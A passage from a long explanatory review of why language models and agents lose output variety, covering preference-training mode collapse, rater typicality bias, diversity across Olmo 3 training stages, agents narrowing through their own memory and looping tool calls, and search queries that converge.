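The advantage a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Say the model gives A half the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent of the time, where A and B are right (reward 1) and C is wrong (reward 0). The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. But the model samples A more often, so the push on A is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, while the push on B is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A's lead over B therefore grows, although A is no better. As A becomes more likely, the push on it also gets larger. This happens only when some answer is worse, because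 if every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be 0. The effect also slows as C disappears.

In a test on a grid with four equally good goals, a model trained with a standard method put most of its probability on one of them. Sinha and colleagues consider such a collapse inevitable whenever training maximises average reward, and say that a KL penalty only pushes against it. Their claim holds mathematically for an idealised model that trains indefinitely without a penalty. Only measurements can show how far a real training run moves towards collapse.

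### Raters who like familiar text

None of this explains why one answer should earn more than another when both are good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, whose title refers to a prompting remedy, trace the difference to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have met them before or can process them easily. If raters do the same, the reward contains a bonus for text that is typical, and a base model's own probabilities are a convenient measure of typicality:

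```
r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α ln π_base(y|x) + noise
```

Here α is the strength of the bias. Inside the exponential, the bonus turns into a power of the base probability, and the solution becomes:

```
π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^γ exp( β r_true(x,y) ),     γ = 1 + αβ
```

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Any α above 0 makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the base model's preferences. If the base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, a γ of 3 makes the split 77 to 23, and a γ of 10 makes it 98 to 2. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60 to 40, so in this account training makes the model favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

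To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an error of 0.07.

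The bias is therefore well supported, at least in that collection, but its size is harder to determine. One answer can be better than another without being more correct. Familiar wording is often clearer, so some of what *Verbalized Sampling* counts as bias may be a sensible preference for clarity. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, so one can't calculate how much variety a model will lose just by inserting 0.57 into the formula.

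### A lighthouse keeper named Elias

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the cause in the training data. They asked four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write a story. They sent each model five phrasings of the request, 1,000 times per phrasing. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51 percent of the stories, and a character named Elias in 26.5 percent. More than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

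The Allen Institute publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the same words.

| Where | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's initial training text | 4.0 |
| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 |
| Stories written by the four models | 2,428 |

The name is more common in the post-training stories than anywhere else in the data, but the models use it 46 times as often as it appears in those stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or just under 4 percent, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 percent in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. The stories without any of the words included a lot of fan fiction and some adult content.

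These counts rule out simple copying, since a model that reproduced the proportions of its data would rarely write about lighthouses. They are consistent with the data supplying some candidates and the reward then magnifying a small advantage that some of them have. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that the advantage was safety, because a story about a lighthouse keeper involves neither copyrighted characters nor sex. Nobody has yet tested this by retraining a model without those stories.

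The name Elias is also hard to explain by typicality. If raters' taste for the familiar were the only cause, training should have exaggerated what was already common in the base model, but this name was rare in the text that the base model learned from. A base model might still favour the name when asked only to "write a story", which Hamilton and Mimno did not measure. Typicality may explain why models settle on a quiet, conventional kind of story, but not why they settle on this particular one.

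### Which stage removes the most variety

Early evidence pointed to preference training. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF made summaries less diverse, both for a single prompt and across prompts. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction-following tasks.

The Allen Institute has released its Olmo 3 models from every training stage, so Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could measure diversity after each one in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics to fiction, and calculated the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. They compared three versions trained from the same base model: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which went straight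 to reinforcement learning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while it was being trained to imitate examples, before any preference training. Its roughly 2.3 million examples came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Think then had little variety left for preference training with DPO to remove. The Instruct model's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model but used examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of that gain.

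Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when a model's answers lose variety and how suddenly, but not how much variety is left at the end, since both versions ended with nearly the same amount. The two versions differ in more than their data, so the comparison does not isolate the data's effect. When the researchers made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell on many tasks but the answers did not regain their variety, so the narrowing was in the model itself rather than a result of reasoning aloud.

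RL-Zero had no KL penalty, so it tests the claim that maximising average reward inevitably leads to collapse. It kept 93 percent of its diversity. Such training may end in collapse if it continues forever, but these runs were nowhere near that point. The last stage, reinforcement learning, can still greatly reduce diversity on a single task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37 percent of the base model's. RL-Zero's variety also came with lower accuracy, as its variants solved between 50 and 61 percent of those problems, against 93 percent for Think.

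A model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers, and that loss of variety is desirable. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only, for the six tasks where a program can check them. On a test of following precise instructions, 83 percent of the lost diversity was still missing among the correct answers, so most of the loss was a narrowing in the range of correct answers. The figure was between 57 and 64 percent for mathematics. For two sets of programming problems it was 38 percent and under 10 percent, so most of the diversity lost there had come from errors.

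Post-training also reduced variety in fiction, where there are no wrong answers to remove. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt had a Vendi Score, a measure of variety, of 6.9, which fell to about 2.6 after post-training. A language model acting as judge preferred the later stories more than 97 percent of the time. Wording, however, became more varied over the same training, with the Think model's score on an index of distinct phrases rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

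### How large the effect is

The size of the effect depends a good deal on what the model is compared with. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models with human writing that had probably been part of the training data. They took ten reviews of each of 742 books from the review site Goodreads and had several models write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier then labelled every review as positive or negative.

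An average rating above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 means almost unanimous praise for a book. In the human reviews, 2.8 percent of books reached that level, compared with 5.9 percent in reviews by the base model Llama 2. The share rose to 44.7 percent for Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning, and 82.1 percent for Llama 2's own chat version, which had gone through RLHF. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it was 100 percent. Different developers trained Vicuna and the chat version, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, and all these models are now old. Still, the jump from 5.9 percent is too large to be explained by the base model's training text.

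On 100 easy programming problems, the models' correct solutions were far more alike than people's, by a measure that plagiarism-detection software uses. The models were also right more than twice as often as the average human programmer.

*Artificial Hivemind* extended the question to many models and found similar answers across a wide range of model families and sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that its similarity scores are a poor measure of the size of the effect.

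One way around that problem is to ask which of two texts is closer to a third, without scoring either. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 writing prompts from Reddit, each with two short stories by different people, and had ten models each write two stories per prompt. An automatic method then made 53,240 comparisons, each time choosing which of two candidates told a story more similar to a reference story. In a sample also judged by human annotators, the method agreed with them 82 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 86 percent of the time.

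When the reference was a model's story and one candidate was the same model's other attempt, the method picked that candidate in 80 to 90 percent of cases for most of the models. When the reference was a person's story, the method picked another person's story from the same prompt in only 30.8 percent of cases, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as the models converging on an average story, which moderately resembles many human stories but lacks the differences between them. Consistent with this, the rate for people was lowest, at 6.8 percent, in comparisons with four of the strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and rose to 50 percent in comparisons with small OLMo models. These last two figures come from a different automatic judge and include only its most confident judgments.

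The two human stories were always by different people, whereas the same model wrote both of its stories. A single novelist given the same prompt twice might also repeat herself. The gap of 50 points or more between models and people is therefore probably too harsh a measure for an agent that replaces one columnist. It is a fairer measure for a model that thousands of people use, or for a group of agents meant to supply different points of view.

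### Models that vary too much

Post-trained models aren't always too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, yet on programming problems the ratio of model matches to human matches was sometimes below 1. This can happen when a model hasn't learned how often people give each answer, which can make it either too varied or too narrow. If 90 percent of people give one answer and 10 percent another, two people match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that picks each answer half the time matches itself with probability 0.5, a ratio of 0.61. If people are evenly split and the model leans 90 to 10, the ratio is 1.64.

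In the result for programs, some of the extra variety may be mistakes, because the models' programs only had to be readable as code, while the human programs had all passed the tests.

What happened next is stronger evidence. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on answers from three large opinion surveys, and separately on the human programs. With more data, the ratios moved toward 1, from above where the model had been too narrow and from below where it had been too varied. A theorem explains why. If p is the distribution of human answers, q is the model's, and C is the chance of a match, then:

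```
| C(p) − C(q) |  ≤  √ KL( p || q )
```

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the right-hand side, so a model that fits its examples well enough must also come close to their diversity. The training has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. This agrees with the history of Olmo 3, where Olmo 3 Think became narrow by imitating two other models, and Olmo 3 Instruct regained some variety by imitating a wider range of sources.

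The theorem provides no such guarantee for preference training, whose target is π* rather than the distribution of human answers. With more ratings, a developer can estimate raters' preferences more accurately, but β stays the same. If 55 percent of raters prefer one kind of story, collecting more ratings will confirm that figure, and the trained model may still tell that kind of story nearly every time.

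## How does an agent narrow itself by reading its own output?

Post-training sets the probabilities a model starts with. Those probabilities keep changing as an agent runs, because its earlier outputs are part of the context for the next one. An agent can therefore develop a fixation that the model did not have at the start.

### The feedback loop

A radio agent might end one segment with an unusual catchphrase. The software stores the transcript and includes it in the model's context for the next segment, which makes the phrase more likely than it was the first time. If the model uses it again, the context contains it twice. Older transcripts eventually stop fitting into the context, but retrieval can bring them back because it treats passages with the catchphrase as similar to a current segment that also contains it.

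Whether one theme takes over depends on how strongly the model responds to what it reads. Suppose an agent writes one post a day, about either bees or bridges, and starts with one note on each in its memory. Every post adds a note. With b notes on bees and r notes on bridges, let the chance that the next post is about bees be:

```
P(bees) = b^γ / ( b^γ + r^γ )
```

At γ = 0 the agent ignores its notes. At γ = 1 it chooses subjects in proportion to how often they appear in its notes, and above 1 it chooses the most common subject even more often than its share of the notes would suggest.

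| Notes on bees / bridges | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 / 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 / 1 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 5 / 1 | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 10 / 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Suppose the first post is about bees. At γ = 1, there is an 18 percent chance that the next nine posts are also about bees, and the agent is certain to return to bridges eventually. At γ = 2, the chance of nine more bee posts is 60 percent, and there is a 54 percent chance that the agent never writes about bridges again.

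Retrieval by relevance can produce this kind of exaggeration even if the model only follows the proportions in its context. If an agent's memory holds six notes on bees and four on bridges, and its context has room for five, a random selection would include three on bees, on average. A search for notes similar to yesterday's post about bees would return five on bees. The notes on bridges would still be in memory but would have no influence on today's post.

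The toy model also shows how to tell self-conditioning apart from mode collapse. Self-conditioning alone narrows each run but doesn't make the runs alike, since half would settle on bees and half on bridges. Mode collapse makes runs alike from the first output. If a model already leans towards bees, both causes act together and most runs settle on bees. The programming runs of Cai and colleagues settled on different families of solutions, which fits the pattern of self-conditioning alone.

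### Induction heads

Part of a language model's tendency to continue a pattern comes from induction heads. These are a type of attention head, a component that carries information forward from earlier words in the context. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* illustrates them with the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The induction head finds the earlier "cat" and makes the word that followed it, "sat", more likely to come next.

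*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Two attention heads in different layers of the model produce it. The first adds to each word a trace of the word before it, so "sat" carries the information that it came after "cat". The second, called the induction head, finds an earlier word whose trace matches the current word and copies that earlier word.

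Models need to be able to continue patterns in their context. A user who gives three examples of a format and expects a fourth relies on this ability. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats induction heads as crucial for learning from a few examples in the context, so removing them to stop an agent from repeating itself would risk removing its ability to learn this way.

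Literal copying would explain a repeated catchphrase better than a theme that recurs in new words. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads in large models do much more to help the model learn from context than the copying researchers use to identify them. If so, they could also help continue a theme, but the evidence for that is less direct.

Other parts of the model contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) examined neurons that respond to repetitive text in three small models. In Gemma-2B, these neurons clustered in the same layers as the induction heads. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the layers did not overlap strongly. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory in which induction heads dominate the output, leaving the other heads with little influence. It also describes a separate mechanism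 in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks, and a loop continues even when the context has no pattern to copy.

Researchers also disagree about whether repetition comes from these circuits or from repetitive training text. The two explanations overlap because the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form (*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, 2026).

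### Planting mistakes in the history

An agent that repeats itself might have written the same things without reading its past output. Showing that the reading matters requires changing the history and keeping everything else the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether a model makes more mistakes when its history contains mistakes.

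The researchers gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even when the total it started from was wrong.

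Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even with no errors in the history, so a long context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason before they answer were not affected by earlier mistakes. The researchers attribute the effect of earlier errors to training: a model trained to predict likely text learns to continue in the manner of what it has read, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

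The result is strong evidence that self-conditioning exists, though it concerns wrong sums rather than repeated ideas. The strength of the effect also depends on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used a counter that only went up by one, and the counter stayed accurate where the running sum failed.

### Three agents with nothing to talk about

Kong and colleagues ran the main experiment on meaning, in which three copies of a model talked in a closed loop. The copies took turns in random order. The researchers told them only that they were in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they liked. Each copy's context held these instructions, the agents' identities, the latest rounds of conversation and older passages retrieved by relevance from a long-term memory. Another model sorted and delivered the messages without adding content.

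The experiment used five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4-mini, Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had three runs of 1,000 rounds, for 15 runs in total. The researchers divided each run into 100 stretches of ten rounds and calculated an embedding for each stretch.

| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first ten rounds | – | 0.192 (last 500 rounds) |
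| Vendi Score, divided by the number of texts | 0.716 (first third) | 0.696 (last third) |
| Effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch | 2.38 (first 100 rounds) | 1.65 (last 100 rounds) |
| Share of the leading topic | 71% | 84% |

The distance of 0.192 means the conversations stayed close to where they began. Over the second half of the runs, the distance grew by 0.001 per 100 rounds, which is indistinguishable from no growth. As a check that embedding distance reflected meaning, two other language models rated the similarity of 200 pairs of stretches of conversation without seeing the distances. Their ratings fell as distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

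Distance from the start does not measure spread, however. A conversation could change subject every day and stay equally far from its first one, just as a person can walk around a town without getting further from its centre. The size of the distance is also hard to interpret, because an embedding of a long passage blends everything in it, which tends to bring long passages closer together.

The Vendi Score measures spread, and it hardly changed. The researchers repeatedly drew ten fragments of 16 tokens each from the same part of a run. The effective number of different fragments fell from 7.16 to 6.96 out of ten. The 95 percent interval for the change in the normalised score is −0.038 to −0.003, so the decline is probably real, but a reader wouldn't notice it. Fragments of 16 tokens are shorter than many sentences, so the score detects changes in phrasing better than changes in subject.

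The topic analysis provides the best evidence that the conversations narrowed over time. It used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that doesn't rely on embeddings. The method finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimates how much of each topic a text contains. With 20 topics, the effective number of topics in a stretch fell by about 31 percent, and topics changed less from one stretch to the next. The narrowing appeared in all 60 combinations of settings the researchers tried, from 10 topics to 50.

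None of these measures shows that the agents' own past caused the narrowing. Kong and colleagues tested for this with file compression, which stores repeated text in less space. Late parts of a conversation compressed better when they followed that conversation's own history than when they followed the history of another run of the same model, and the difference was larger than for early parts. If the repetition came only from habits the model brings to every conversation, both histories would have helped equally. So at least some of the later text depended on what that conversation already contained.

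The model's habits also affected what the agents talked about. Phi-4's conversations fell into two clusters, and both appeared in all three of its runs. One was about clarifying tasks and structuring responses, and the other was about feedback, learning and implementation. The agents had no task to do, and they talked like assistants waiting for one. Their training probably led them to this subject, and the memory may then have kept them on it.

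The effect doesn't require a group. Kong and colleagues ran single agents for 200 rounds with the same kind of memory and nobody to talk to, and these agents slowed down in the same way. In one test with GPT-4-mini, switching off the long-term memory did not widen the range of meanings, but the agents could still see their most recent rounds, so they were reading their own output.

### A comparison with people

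Any long conversation tends to stay somewhat on its subject, so Kong and colleagues compared conversations between models with Reddit in two ways. The first comparison used 2,000 discussion threads and measured how far each comment was from the first comment in its thread. By the 92nd message, the average distance was 0.748 for people and 0.458 for models. Differences in message length explained only part of the gap.

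For the second comparison, the researchers took six questions from the forum r/AskReddit and had groups of three agents discuss the same questions. They compared 20,000 tokens of each discussion.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the start | 0.507 | 0.367 |
| Vendi Score, divided by the number of texts | 0.562 | 0.249 |

In the second row, 20 passages from people had as much variety as about 11 completely different ones, while 20 from agents had only as much as about five.

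This is a large difference, but most of it was there from the start, so little of it can be due to feedback that builds up over a run. In the first comparison, the gap was already 0.41 at the second message and had shrunk to 0.29 by the 92nd. In the second, the agents' Vendi Score fell by only 0.015 between the beginning and the end of the discussion, while the people's rose by 0.025. A likelier reason for the gap is that one model wrote all of the agents' text, while the human text came from many people with different opinions and lives.

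After the researchers adjusted for the number of contributors, most of the difference remained (0.126 of the 0.140 in distance, and 0.225 of the 0.313 in the Vendi Score). But the agent groups never had more than three members, so the adjustment relies on an estimate of what a much larger group of agents would have done. Three people in a room would be a closer match, though even they would not be in a closed loop, because they would bring in whatever they had read or done that day.

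### Evidence from inside a model

Kong and colleagues looked for a mechanism by running transcripts of the conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose internal workings can be inspected. They first identified the model's induction heads using random sequences of tokens repeated twice. Then they searched the transcripts for tokens that had already appeared several times with different continuations, one of which was more common than the others.

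The four strongest induction heads gave 21.4 percent of their attention to places where the common continuation had occurred, and 12.9 percent to comparable places where a different one had occurred. Across 759 cases, the model's score for the common continuation was on average 3.92 higher than its score for the rival. These scores are logarithmic, so the common continuation was typically about 50 times as probable. It was the model's top prediction 61 percent of the time. Its lead over the rival was also larger in stretches where the heads attended to it more strongly.

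This is what we would expect if induction heads drove the loop, but it doesn't prove that they do. Any good predictor favours the continuation that has been most common so far. The heads' preference for such continuations grew during the conversations, but the trend was weak (p = 0.038). Llama-3-8B-Instruct was also reading conversations written by other agents, and the researchers did not switch off its heads to see whether a conversation would then stay varied. They call feedback that reinforces the dominant content of the history a candidate mechanism.

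The loss of rare words is further evidence of narrowing. After 200 rounds, 92 percent of the words that were most common early on were still in use, compared with 17 percent of the rarest. Part of that difference would arise in any writing, because a rare word is less likely than a common one to appear again later in the text.

The paper also draws parallels with information theory, which the researchers call analogies. One is the data processing inequality. If each state of a system depends only on the state before it, then:

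```
I(S_0 ; S_t)  ≤  I(S_0 ; S_(t−1))
```

I is mutual information, S_0 is the starting state and S_t is the state at step t. Information about the start can be lost but never regained. This does not imply that variety shrinks. For example, repeatedly shuffling a deck of cards removes all trace of its original order, but the deck still passes through as many different orders as before.

Another parallel comes from algorithmic information theory, where a closed system's output can be only slightly more complex than the system and its starting text combined. That limit applies to processes without randomness, but the agents chose words at a temperature of 0.9, so chance added something new at every step. Only experiments can show whether it added anything interesting.

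Kong and colleagues also fitted a curve to the first 50 rounds of each run, assuming that a closed system settles at a steady level. The curve predicted the distance from the start in the last 50 rounds with an average error of 0.060. The early rounds therefore partly showed where each run would settle, although many processes that level off would produce a similar curve.

### Two base models in conversation

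Self-conditioning doesn't need post-training. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models trained by different companies, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B. Each model read the other's text and continued it, 50 tokens at a time, for 25 turns. The 50 conversations started with sentences from novels, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and GPT-4o.

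The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into a loop. One that began with train stations at night moved on to coffee shops and then to a list that started with "I like to go to the local grocery store" and continued with the local pharmacy, post office, library and so on. Each sentence repeated the same pattern with a new noun. Once a loop had started, both models kept it going.

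These are old models, and they had no instructions to hold a conversation, so the 70 percent rate is weak evidence about a modern agent. The other 15 conversations avoided a loop but didn't all stay interesting. Some drifted far from their subject or suddenly switched to computer code or lists of numbers.

### Agents with work to do

Tool results give an agent reasons to change course, but it can still repeat itself, sometimes because it remembers too little. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop in *DeLoop* as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with the same details and the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls to solve.

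| What the agent could see of its history | Runs with at least one loop |
|---|---|
| All of it | 29.0% |
| A summary of older steps once the history passed 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| A summary of older steps once the history passed 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |

To find out why summaries made loops more common, the researchers prepared two versions of each of 300 histories, one with the agent's latest completed call and one without it. The agent immediately repeated the call in 3.3 percent of attempts when the history included it and in 48.8 percent when it didn't. A record of past work therefore greatly reduces this kind of repetition, whereas the catchphrase example would suggest an increase.

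Having a record of its calls doesn't always stop an agent from repeating them. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. When the researchers tried a filter that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, the agent still proposed calls it had already made in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as without the filter.

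Runs that contained a loop failed more often than runs that didn't. Qwen3-8B failed 85 percent of runs with a loop and 68 percent of those without one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 and 12 percent. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so these differences don't show how much harm the loops did.

The same stored text can be both a record of what the agent has done and an example of how to carry on. The agent mostly uses a past tool call as a record, because repeating it gains nothing. It is more likely to copy a catchphrase or a line of argument, unless it checks its drafts against its earlier work. This may be why Cai and colleagues improved their agents by deleting the conversation and keeping the files, which removed the examples but preserved the results.

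Memory can also carry mistakes forward. Many agents write down general rules after a task, such as a strategy that seemed to work, and retrieve them for later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a bad rule could return after being deleted. The agent follows the rule, the software stores a record of what the agent did, and the agent later derives a new rule with the same error from that record. The paper calls this error reproduction.

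In the main test of stored rules, agents wrote guidance from past records and used it on the current task. One version then kept the guidance for later tasks, while the other discarded it. Both versions practiced for ten rounds before the final test on new tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Success, guidance kept | Success, guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
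| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Keeping the guidance made the agents worse in all four cases, most of all with the weaker model. But stored rules can help when they are correct. In a separate test on 30 tasks, success rose from 23 to 40 percent when the researchers supplied correct rules, and was 20 percent with incorrect ones.

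The evidence that errors spread through new rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it had retrieved the rule. In most of the six settings, new rules were flagged more often if they came from records involving a flagged rule. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make both the old and new rules look harmful. The researchers say that these figures cannot establish a cause. They also measured success rather than variety, so the study shows that agents can get stuck with poor guidance, but not that they had fewer ideas.

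### Some models collapse more readily than others

Kong and colleagues found that different models narrowed in different ways. A classifier trained on short conversations correctly identified which model had produced a round of a 1,000-round conversation 97 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The researchers measured the direction of change in four models, and conversations in all four moved from making statements towards asking questions. GPT-5.6 Luna also became more detached in tone, while the other three became warmer. The researchers found no sign that more capable models narrowed less.

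*Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports larger differences between small models. It is an informal web page by Strix, an AI agent that Tim Kellogg built, and it describes experiments in which a model could talk only to itself. A stretch counted as collapsed if at least three replies in a row had a similarity above 0.9.

| Model | Runs | Share of the conversation that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before each reply | 3 | 0% |
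| Qwen3-8B, replying directly | 3 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1 | 0% |
| Ministral-3B | 3 | 0 to 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 61% |

The models also repeated different things. Llama-3.2-3B got stuck writing code, GPT-4o-mini kept filling in the same proposal template, and Qwen3-8B kept offering further help. Most models had one to three runs, so the percentages could easily change in a larger experiment.

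The contrast between the two versions of Qwen3-8B agrees with the finding of Sinha, Arun and colleagues that reasoning models were not affected by mistakes in their history. A model that works out each step afresh may depend less on the pattern of its earlier answers. But both results concern wrong sums and nearly identical replies, which are fairly obvious failures. A reasoning model could avoid both and still keep returning to one subject. Olmo 3 Think, for example, reasons before it answers, yet its answers are much less varied than its base model's, even with no long history to imitate.

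## How do narrow or shared inputs make outputs alike?

An agent can repeat itself even when its model has no favourite answers and its memory is empty. Take the earlier agent that reads one of four articles and writes one of two equally likely posts about it, for a total of 3 bits of entropy. If its search tool returned the same article every day, only the model's own 1 bit would remain. Inputs can't contribute more variety to the outputs than they have themselves:

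```
I(X;Y) ≤ H(X)
```

Inputs can also be varied but shared. If two such agents each pick an article at random, the chance that they pick the same one is 1 in 4, and the chance that they then write the same post about it is 1 in 2, so the chance of matching posts on a given day is 1 in 8. If both receive the same randomly chosen article, that chance rises to 1 in 2, though each agent's own posts are as varied as before.

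### From one assignment to the same pages

An agent with a standing assignment, such as a weekly post about AI security, starts each time from the same instructions and turns them into search queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the median number of queries per prompt ranged from 2 for Claude to 4 for Grok, and that the queries contained far fewer terms than the prompts. This step can drop details that might have led to different pages.

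A search agent's later queries tend to stay close to its earlier ones. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of one such agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, in which each search returned ten documents. Consecutive queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.237 for queries from different runs. The second search returned 7.6 new documents on average and the third 6.6, so after three searches the agent had seen about 24 different documents instead of 30. From the eighth search onward, only 3.9 of the ten were new. Some of this overlap is appropriate because the agent should stick to its question, but an agent that asks much the same question every week would have the same problem on a larger scale.

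An agent's earlier search results also shape its later searches. Martins (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, examined 14.44 million search requests from agents and could often trace new query terms to pages the agent had already retrieved. Agents grew more repetitive over the course of fact-finding sessions, but kept exploring more broadly in sessions that required reasoning. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), agents alternate between heavily rewriting a query and resubmitting an old one, and exact repeats appear from about the third step, probably when the agent is stuck.

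Agents that repeat queries tend to do worse. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the share of near-identical consecutive queries correlated at −0.83 with accuracy across agents. That compares only a few agents, and weaker agents may get stuck more often. In one case, GLM 5.1 misread a clue, stuck with that reading and answered with a Himalayan bird when the clue pointed to Idaho. Kimi K2.6, which changed its angle in 70 percent of its moves, found the right answer with almost the same number of searches.

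A fixed assignment can still lead to different pages. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which people with the same information need wrote queries that retrieved substantially different documents. It also cites a finding that models' queries vary more in syntax than people's do. The search tool also affects how many different documents an agent sees. In *SAGE* (2026), where each search returned five documents, agents got 2.97 different documents per search from BM25, a traditional keyword method, and 1.98 from ReasonIR, which uses a language model.

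### Chatbots compared with a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of sources affects the variety of what models write. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 phrasings per topic. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the effective number of different claims per topic, both in the responses and in up to 40 pages that Google returned for each topic.

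| Source of the claims | Effective number of different claims |
|---|---|
| Models answering from training alone (estimated average) | 940 |
| The same models with passages from web pages (estimated average) | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

The search results were thus 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5's answers. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news release about the study, reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but the correct figure is about 16 percent. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a lower bound, because the 40 pages covered a smaller share of what search could offer than the responses did of what the models could produce. They also found that most model families had become more varied since late 2022, so the gap won't necessarily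 grow.

Giving models web passages raised the effective number of claims by about 70 percent, and the gain tended to be larger when the search results were more varied. The correlation was 0.73 across 13 groups of topics, one for each of 12 countries and one for general subjects. The researchers searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. Thirteen groups are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is consistent with narrow sources limiting what a model can write. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if text written by models comes to dominate the sources.

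### Answers that become sources

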